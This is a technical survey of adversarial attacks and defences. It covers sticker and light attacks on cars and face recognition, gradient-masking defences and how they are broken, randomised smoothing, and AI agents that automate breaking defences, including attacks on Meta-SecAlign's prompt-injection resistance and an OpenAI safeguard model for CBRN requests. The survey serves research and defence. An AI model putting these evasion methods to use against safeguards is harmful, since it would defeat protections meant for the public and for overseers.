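With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a disparity of 25 or 5 pixels and calculate a distance of 12 or 60 metres, respectively.

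Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A self-driving system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates, so it does not show how reliable the attack is.

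The pattern doesn't have to be computed from a network's gradients. Rampazzi points out that the same error can occur naturally, for example with a striped fence, so ordinary stripes may be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to brake. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead optimises a texture for an object's surface so that the estimated depth blends into the background. It reports that the texture caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in tests with a full set of driving software.

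### Traffic signs and production cars

Researchers have fooled individual commercial cars, but their tests don't show how many other cars are vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

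Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both. The team rebuilt three published sticker attacks, including the one by Evtimov and colleagues, and computed each on two surrogate detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, driving past each sign three times.

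The stickers hid the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. Both of the successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognises both kinds of sign. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, but 84 failures in 84 runs are strong evidence that these attacks seldom work on these cars. The average success rate can still understate the risk, because an attacker targeting a known car would choose stickers that work on it. Every car of that model with the same software would probably miss the same sign.

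Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be one reason for the low rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

If the approach to a sign consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and memorise the sign, then hiding it requires success on every stretch:

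f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

Each f is the attack success rate on one stretch. Making a false sign appear requires only one success:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% on each, a hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measurements on detectors whose weights the attacker knew. The attack by Evtimov and colleagues fooled the detector an average of 56.8% of the time over the approach, but by the formula it would hide a sign from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time.

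The result depends heavily on how long a car needs to memorise a sign. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. An attack that succeeds on 90% of stretches would hide the sign about 79% of the time if memorising takes a second, but less than 1% of the time if it takes a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues found only that one second was enough, and averaged over shorter times. The formula also probably underestimates the attack's chances because it treats the stretches as independent, the same problem as with consecutive frames in the tracking tests.

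Of the two cars that recognise stop signs, the stickers fooled the one with memory, while the one without it resisted all six versions of the attack, so memory doesn't explain the difference. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own networks probably explains much of it.

Hiding a sign may also have been harder in these tests than it would be on a road. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than four, so the car would have fewer chances to memorise the sign. They did not test appearing attacks on the cars, although their formulas suggest that these are the greater danger.

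### Coloured light and face recognition

Face-recognition systems usually have several stages. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked a system with three stages. An anti-spoofing model checks whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a picture, a second model checks image quality, and a third matches the face to an identity.

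In the AdvColor attack, the attacker shines coloured light on a printed portrait of the person they want to impersonate. Only the anti-spoofing model has to make a mistake, because the matching model correctly recognises the person in the portrait and the system then admits the attacker.

The attacker has to choose only three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. The program starts with 30 random colours and tries them on a digital copy of the portrait while varying the brightness, angle and blur. It moves the colours towards the ones that worked best and repeats. It uses only the anti-spoofing model's label and the quality score, with no gradients. In simulation, the search took an average of 24,315 queries.

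For the physical test, Cao and colleagues photographed the prints with an iPhone, using a light and tripod that cost less than $38. Under ordinary light, the anti-spoofing model accepted 7% of the prints as live faces. In the best arrangement of light and camera, it accepted 96%, and the success rate against all three stages was 88%. A fixed purple light that needed no new search reached 87%, but only 42% when the camera was 30 degrees to one side.

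These rates are for research models. Cao and colleagues also tried 500 photographs, taken in light of randomly chosen colours, on two companies' anti-spoofing models, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. They could not send enough queries to search for the best colours, so a determined attacker might do better. But the research model accepted 7% of prints without coloured light, so rates this low do not show that the light helped. One company's model often rejected pictures taken in coloured light without reaching the anti-spoofing check.

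In the same study, 40 people who work in industry answered a survey on how serious such threats are. 78% thought that visible attacks, including patches and coloured light, were more harmful in practice than small pixel changes, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All 40 said they would consider an attack a serious threat only if the equipment was very cheap. Research papers usually focus more on making perturbations invisible, but this matters little at an unattended door.

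Half of the respondents said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. This is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Cao and colleagues recruited the respondents anonymously through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them descriptions of the attacks along with their success rates. The answers do not show what happened to those customers, or whether anyone had computed a perturbation.

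### How real attackers evade machine learning

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton, which deal with such attackers. They say this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to carry out an attack.

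Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients doesn't show that they never search for perturbations. Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and AdvColor all compute a perturbation without using the victim's gradients. An attacker could also change a file at random until a detector lets it through, a method called fuzzing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients from a surrogate in its main attack, but acknowledges that real attackers might prefer fuzzing.

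*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone can hide a stop sign by putting a bag over it or knocking it down. Computing adversarial stickers takes far more expertise and has the same effect on a car that relies on the sign. Designers already have to prepare for signs blown over by the wind, so protection against missing signs would also limit the damage from stickers. This argument is weaker for appearing attacks, which put a false sign in front of a car, and for attackers who want people to see nothing wrong.

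Attackers have even less reason to use gradients against network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic. An outsider usually has neither the detector's weights nor a way to query it, and the attacker cannot change the traffic measurements freely. Sending more packets, for example, also changes the number of bytes and the length of the connection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, are the most practical attacks in this field. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

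Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a different impression. It states that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their production systems within three years. The two accounts are compatible because researchers carry out many attacks on commercial products, as they did on Tesla's Autopilot. Adversarial machine learning also includes poisoning a model's training data and stealing the model, neither of which requires a perturbation.

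The relay attacks that car thieves use do not add a perturbation. The evidence for compromised relays that do add one comes only from simulations and laboratory experiments.

### Why missing reports prove little

Someone has to recognise an attack before reporting it. If a car misses a stop sign with a few stickers on it, the error looks like an ordinary detection failure. A perturbed photograph that gets past a content filter may never be checked again. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Such organisations are unlikely to be good at noticing attacks, although the survey did not measure this.

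If each attack independently had a 2% chance of being recognised and made public, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 13% after 100 attacks and about 0.2% after 300. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against large numbers of attacks, provided that the chance of recognition isn't far below 2%. Nobody knows what that chance is, and it probably varies widely, because fatal crashes are investigated thoroughly while a spam filter's mistakes aren't investigated at all.

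Even a true absence of attacks would not show that the systems are robust. One of the four production cars missed a stop sign in every run with certain stickers, yet no criminal is known to have used such stickers. People who can get what they want by covering a sign or holding up a photograph have little reason to compute a perturbation. That could change if companies block the simple methods, or if coding agents make computed perturbations just as easy to use.

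## Tests of defences

One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but showing that it works requires ruling out every attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Most proposed defences have been broken. Of those that remain, adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made from its own gradients, has the best record.

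### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one search inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner search is the attacker's usual problem, finding the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer search is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the perturbed images. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, training goes as follows:

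1. The program takes a batch of training images and moves each one to a random point within a budget of 8/255.
2. It runs ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of 2/255, against the network's current weights.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed images, together with a term for the clean ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.
4. It makes new perturbations for the next batch, because the adjusted network has different weaknesses.

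The ten attack steps make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and the earlier example with two features shows why. A classifier that uses only feature A is correct on 84% of clean inputs, and one that uses only the fragile feature B is correct on 98%. If an attacker can shift either feature by 0.2, accuracy falls to 79% with A and 2% with B. Adversarial training therefore favours A, while ordinary training favours B, so adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 14 percentage points.

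RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category, with accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for all robust models in the category whose exact architecture also has a published result with ordinary training.

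| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The gap is wider when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifier of any kind. That classifier scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the leading robust models. Some of that difference comes from architecture and extra training data, so comparing models within one architecture better measures how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. That comparison includes few models in some categories, with only nine exact matches in the L2 category and ten for CIFAR-100.

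The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an adversarially trained network. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself, so small variations there have no effect. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack, so the modification seems to add about 1.6 points to accuracy under attack.

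### How robustness grows with scale

Language models have improved steadily with more parameters, data and computation, so robustness might too. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by adversarially training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. With images of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

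where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays however large they get.

The formula suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they had. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous leader, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same training computation. But the formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors, whereas the best network in the study took a little over 10²¹ operations. These figures are for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

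To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 adversarial images that fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

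The agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. The attack searched for weaknesses in the network, not in people, and three researchers from one team are a small sample. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work which found that images computed against robust networks fool people more often. If so, attacking a more robust network would produce more invalid images and lower the human figure. It is more certain that some test images no longer match their labels. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

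*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4%. None of these attacks used gradients, and resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to computed perturbations, so the results are weaker evidence of adversarial robustness than the title suggests.

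### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if there is no useful gradient to follow, even when adversarial examples exist close to the image. Defensive distillation failed as a defence because it removed the useful gradient but not the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues looked for the same fault in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found it in seven. They broke six of these completely and one partially, using the perturbation budgets from the defences' own papers.

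A defence can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient in several ways. It may contain a step such as rounding, whose output changes only in jumps. It may add randomness, so that one gradient is a poor guide to the next. Or it may run the image through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

Many of the seven put a cleaning stage g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). If g rounds pixel values, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is the slope of the whole system. But the purpose of g is to return nearly the same picture, so the attacker can pretend, for the gradient only, that g does nothing:

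∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

The two-input classifier from the section on attack algorithms illustrates the method. Suppose a defence rounds both brightness values to the nearest tenth before classification. The image at (0.4, 0.4) is still classified as a "cat" with a score of 0.3, but the exact gradient of the score is now zero. The attacker rounds the image, takes the classifier's slopes at the rounded point, and moves the unrounded values by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the score.

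| Step | Slopes at the rounded point | New image | What the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −0.5 | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | −1, +0.5 | (0.52, 0.40) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.10 |
| 3 | −2, +0.5 | (0.58, 0.34) | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.25 |

After three steps the label is "dog", and neither value has moved by more than 0.18.

If a stage changes its input too much for this shortcut, the attacker computes the gradient through a smooth substitute that behaves similarly, while the real stage still computes the output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for both computations made the attack many times weaker or useless. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is expectation over transformation again.

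These attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven defences to zero, and of two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST, although a perfect attack on its underlying principle would have reduced that to zero. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at half the budget.

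A researcher can often spot a faulty attack without designing a new one. An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, since it can replace the picture with another one, so an attack that fails this test is faulty. A problem is also likely if a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or if random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

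The same reasoning applies to *MeanSparse*. The step it adds is flat wherever it replaces a value with the average, so the exact gradient through those values is zero. AutoAttack's Square Attack needs no gradient, which gives some protection against an inflated score. But the gain is only 1.6 points, so an attack that uses a smooth substitute for the added step would be a more convincing test.

### Attacks designed for the defence

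After 2018, researchers who proposed defences increasingly tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the specific defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although their developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. A researcher who wants a defence to hold may well stop looking for attacks sooner than a critic would, though an honest one can also miss the right attack.

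*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on web-shop pages with perturbed content and found that filters protected them much less when the attacker knew about the filter. With JPEG compression as the filter, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The informed attacker used the methods described above, a substitute gradient for JPEG and an average over random draws for the noise. The samples were small, but the 95% intervals for the two attackers do not overlap for either filter.

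Attackers who know nothing about a defence can still defeat it with a better attack. The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes five defences, and none of its attacks takes them into account. The table gives success rates in per cent for perturbations computed on ResNet-50.

| Defence | Plain iteration | Momentum | Gradient relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 40.6 | 49.7 |
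| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 43.1 |
| HGD, a denoising network | 5.9 | 17.9 | 73.6 |
| NRP, a purifying network | 42.3 | 58.5 | 75.4 |
| DiffPure, a diffusion model | 8.7 | 13.3 | 41.3 |

The denoising network looks like the best defence in the first column but is nearly the worst in the last. Adversarial training looks like one of the worst in the first column, but its rate hardly changes across the table. Much of that rate is probably ordinary error, because the benchmark also counts images that the network would have mislabelled anyway.

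### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee would end the cycle of defences and attacks, at least for the attacks it covers. Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee for any classifier. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

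R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. As in the theorem about spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326. The certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a short move leaves most of the cloud where it was. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length r, the leading label's probability is still at least

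Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, it falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 1.16, where another label could draw level.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label, and more if some do not. Every certified answer therefore takes hundreds of times as much computation as a plain one, and there is still a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The network also has to recognise objects through noise with a standard deviation of about 128 brightness steps, which usually reduces accuracy.

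A radius of 1.16 also allows only small changes to an image. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it amounts to about three quarters of a brightness step (1/255) per value. A perturbation that uses the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 on such an image has an L2 length of about 12, ten times the radius. On a smaller CIFAR-10 image, the radius allows about 5.3 steps per value, still less than the 8 steps in that budget. The smoothed classifier in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues was tested on perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 24, so its errors there don't contradict the theorem.

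The certificate does not cover a visible patch, whose L2 length can be 87, or a change in viewpoint or lighting, which alters most of the pixels. It also does not guarantee that the label is right. If the classifier confidently labels a clean photograph of a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that small perturbations will not change that wrong label.

In a chain of components, a certificate for the first stage can protect all the others. If a smoothed classifier passes on only its label, and the label provably stays the same, the later stages receive what they would have received without the attack. The protection is lost if a compromised relay alters the label afterwards, or if the first stage passes on a vector of numbers, since small changes in the vector would still reach the later stages.

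### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. RobustBench also describes them as impossible to standardise, and invites outsiders to submit results. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI agents could automate these attacks. Together, the agents broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code and 87% of those written as exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the defences from real code, broke 30% of them and 79% of the exercises.

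An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the test in detail. From more than 600,000 papers, the team selected 211 defences with public code, most of which no longer ran. This left 51 working implementations, to which they added 24 from a self-study course. An agent is given the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must produce 1,000 perturbed images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half the accuracy on clean ones.

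The agents worked in four stages, and the number of real defences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage shows where it had trouble:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model's gradient computable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterated attack | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences at the first stage because it could not get the code into a usable form. It failed on nine more at the second stage, almost always because part of the defence had no straightforward gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The low success rate is therefore partly due to old research code rather than the strength of the defences. Researchers had already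 broken more than 30 published defences by hand. An attempt by an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

The figure for the best single model rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions of the paper, which also shows how quickly such results go out of date. In 2026, the agents in *Claudini* wrote attacks that beat all earlier automated ones on two defended language models. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in its input, their best attack succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier method. Against a safeguard model from OpenAI, the success rate on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose from under 50% to up to 80%. The agents had developed the attack on Meta's model using unrelated models and a different task.

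Those attacks change text, so they don't show that agents would now break most image defences. But *Claudini* argues that an automated search of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so inventors have little excuse for leaving it out. If an agent fails to break a defence, that is weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that a person's failure is.

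### Defences for chains of components

A chain gives the defender more places to stop a perturbation. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) tested a filter between two stages, using web pages whose owners had altered them to hide manipulative design from an AI detector. The filter checks each page for signs of alteration before it reaches the detector, and it caught 91.0% of ordinary altered pages. When attackers used three surrogate encoders to compute perturbations that would evade the filter, 19.6% of the pages passed it, but only 8.4% also misled the detector. More than half of the perturbations that passed the filter therefore failed at the detector, because the same pattern had to fool both. Adding a warning to the detector's prompt lowered the 8.4% by a further 0.8 percentage points.

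These attackers did not have the filter's weights. The results for JPEG and added noise suggest that an attacker who could compute gradients through both stages would do much better.

The roles are reversed in some radio links, where the transmitter perturbs its own signal to stop eavesdroppers from identifying the device. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, built an eavesdropper that analyses how the signal's frequencies change over time. They argue that the perturbation is confined to parts of this time-frequency representation that matter little for identification. In their tests on recorded signals, the eavesdropper identified devices about as well as the intended receiver, but the perturbation was computed without knowledge of the representation the eavesdropper used. A perturbation computed for that representation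 would be a harder test.

In an authenticated link, the sender computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message that doesn't match its signature, however small the change. Signatures are a mature technology, but their use for AI agents' commands is still only a proposal, and they don't suit a radio relay that has to change what it forwards. They also don't detect errors made before signing. If a perturbed photograph fools an encoder, the encoder will still sign its incorrect output.

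**Comparison with a second path.** The receiver gets the same information by a second path and raises an alarm if the two versions disagree. Wu and colleagues' tests of web agents suggest the limits of this defence, though the agents were not designed for it. GPT-4o sometimes acted on a false caption even when a screenshot contradicted it, and a checker that saw the same false caption did not help.

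The second path therefore has to fail independently of the first, and two networks given the same picture do not. In the transfer benchmark, the best targeted attack computed on ResNet-50 made ViT, a very different network, output the attacker's chosen label on 41.5% of images. A system that compared the two networks would miss roughly that share of attacks, even though the attacker had not used ViT. A second sensor, such as radar beside a camera, should be harder to fool with the same perturbation. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test such a comparison for their radio relay.

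**Training the stages together.** The min-max formula extends naturally to a chain of two networks, f and g:

minimise over the weights of f and g: E[ max over δ₁ and δ₂ of L(g(f(x + δ₁) + δ₂), y) ]

Here δ₁ perturbs the image and δ₂ perturbs the link. Setting δ₂ to zero gives training against an outside attacker, and setting δ₁ to zero gives training against a compromised relay.

Choosing a budget for δ₂ is difficult. If f sends vectors for "cat" and "dog" that lie a distance of 2 apart, a relay that may move them by more than 1 can make either one look like the other, and training g cannot prevent this. Training f at the same time can push the vectors further apart, but this doesn't help if the budget grows with the distance. Joint training also requires one owner for all the stages, which rules out most systems built around someone else's model. It also takes a lot of compute, and Bartoldson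 and colleagues note that other researchers already doubt whether adversarial training is practical for large language and vision-language models by themselves. The leaderboard figures are all for single classifiers, so joint training of chains remains mostly a proposal.

One defence is to limit what a stage may pass on. A vector of 512 numbers at 32 bits each carries 16,384 bits, while a label from a list of ten carries fewer than four. If a stage passes on only the label, a compromised relay cannot add a subtle perturbation and can only send a different label. But one wrong label may be all the attacker needs, and the later stages lose detail that could have exposed the error.

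A designer can instead limit how steeply each stage responds to its input. If three stages can stretch a change by factors of at most 2, 3 and 0.5, the final output is guaranteed to move by at most three times the length of the perturbation. If the attacker perturbs a later stage, the bound is the product of the factors for the stages the perturbation still has to pass through. The guarantee is useful only if the output has a wide enough margin, and a network that responds weakly to every change also tends to respond weakly to differences it needs to detect, such as those between a cat and a dog.

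The memory of agents that store and forward images can be limited, but in the *Agent Smith* simulations smaller albums only delayed the outbreak. *Cowpox*, another tested defence, uses a harmless image that the encoder scores higher than the malicious one, but an attacker who knew about it could look for an image that scores higher still.
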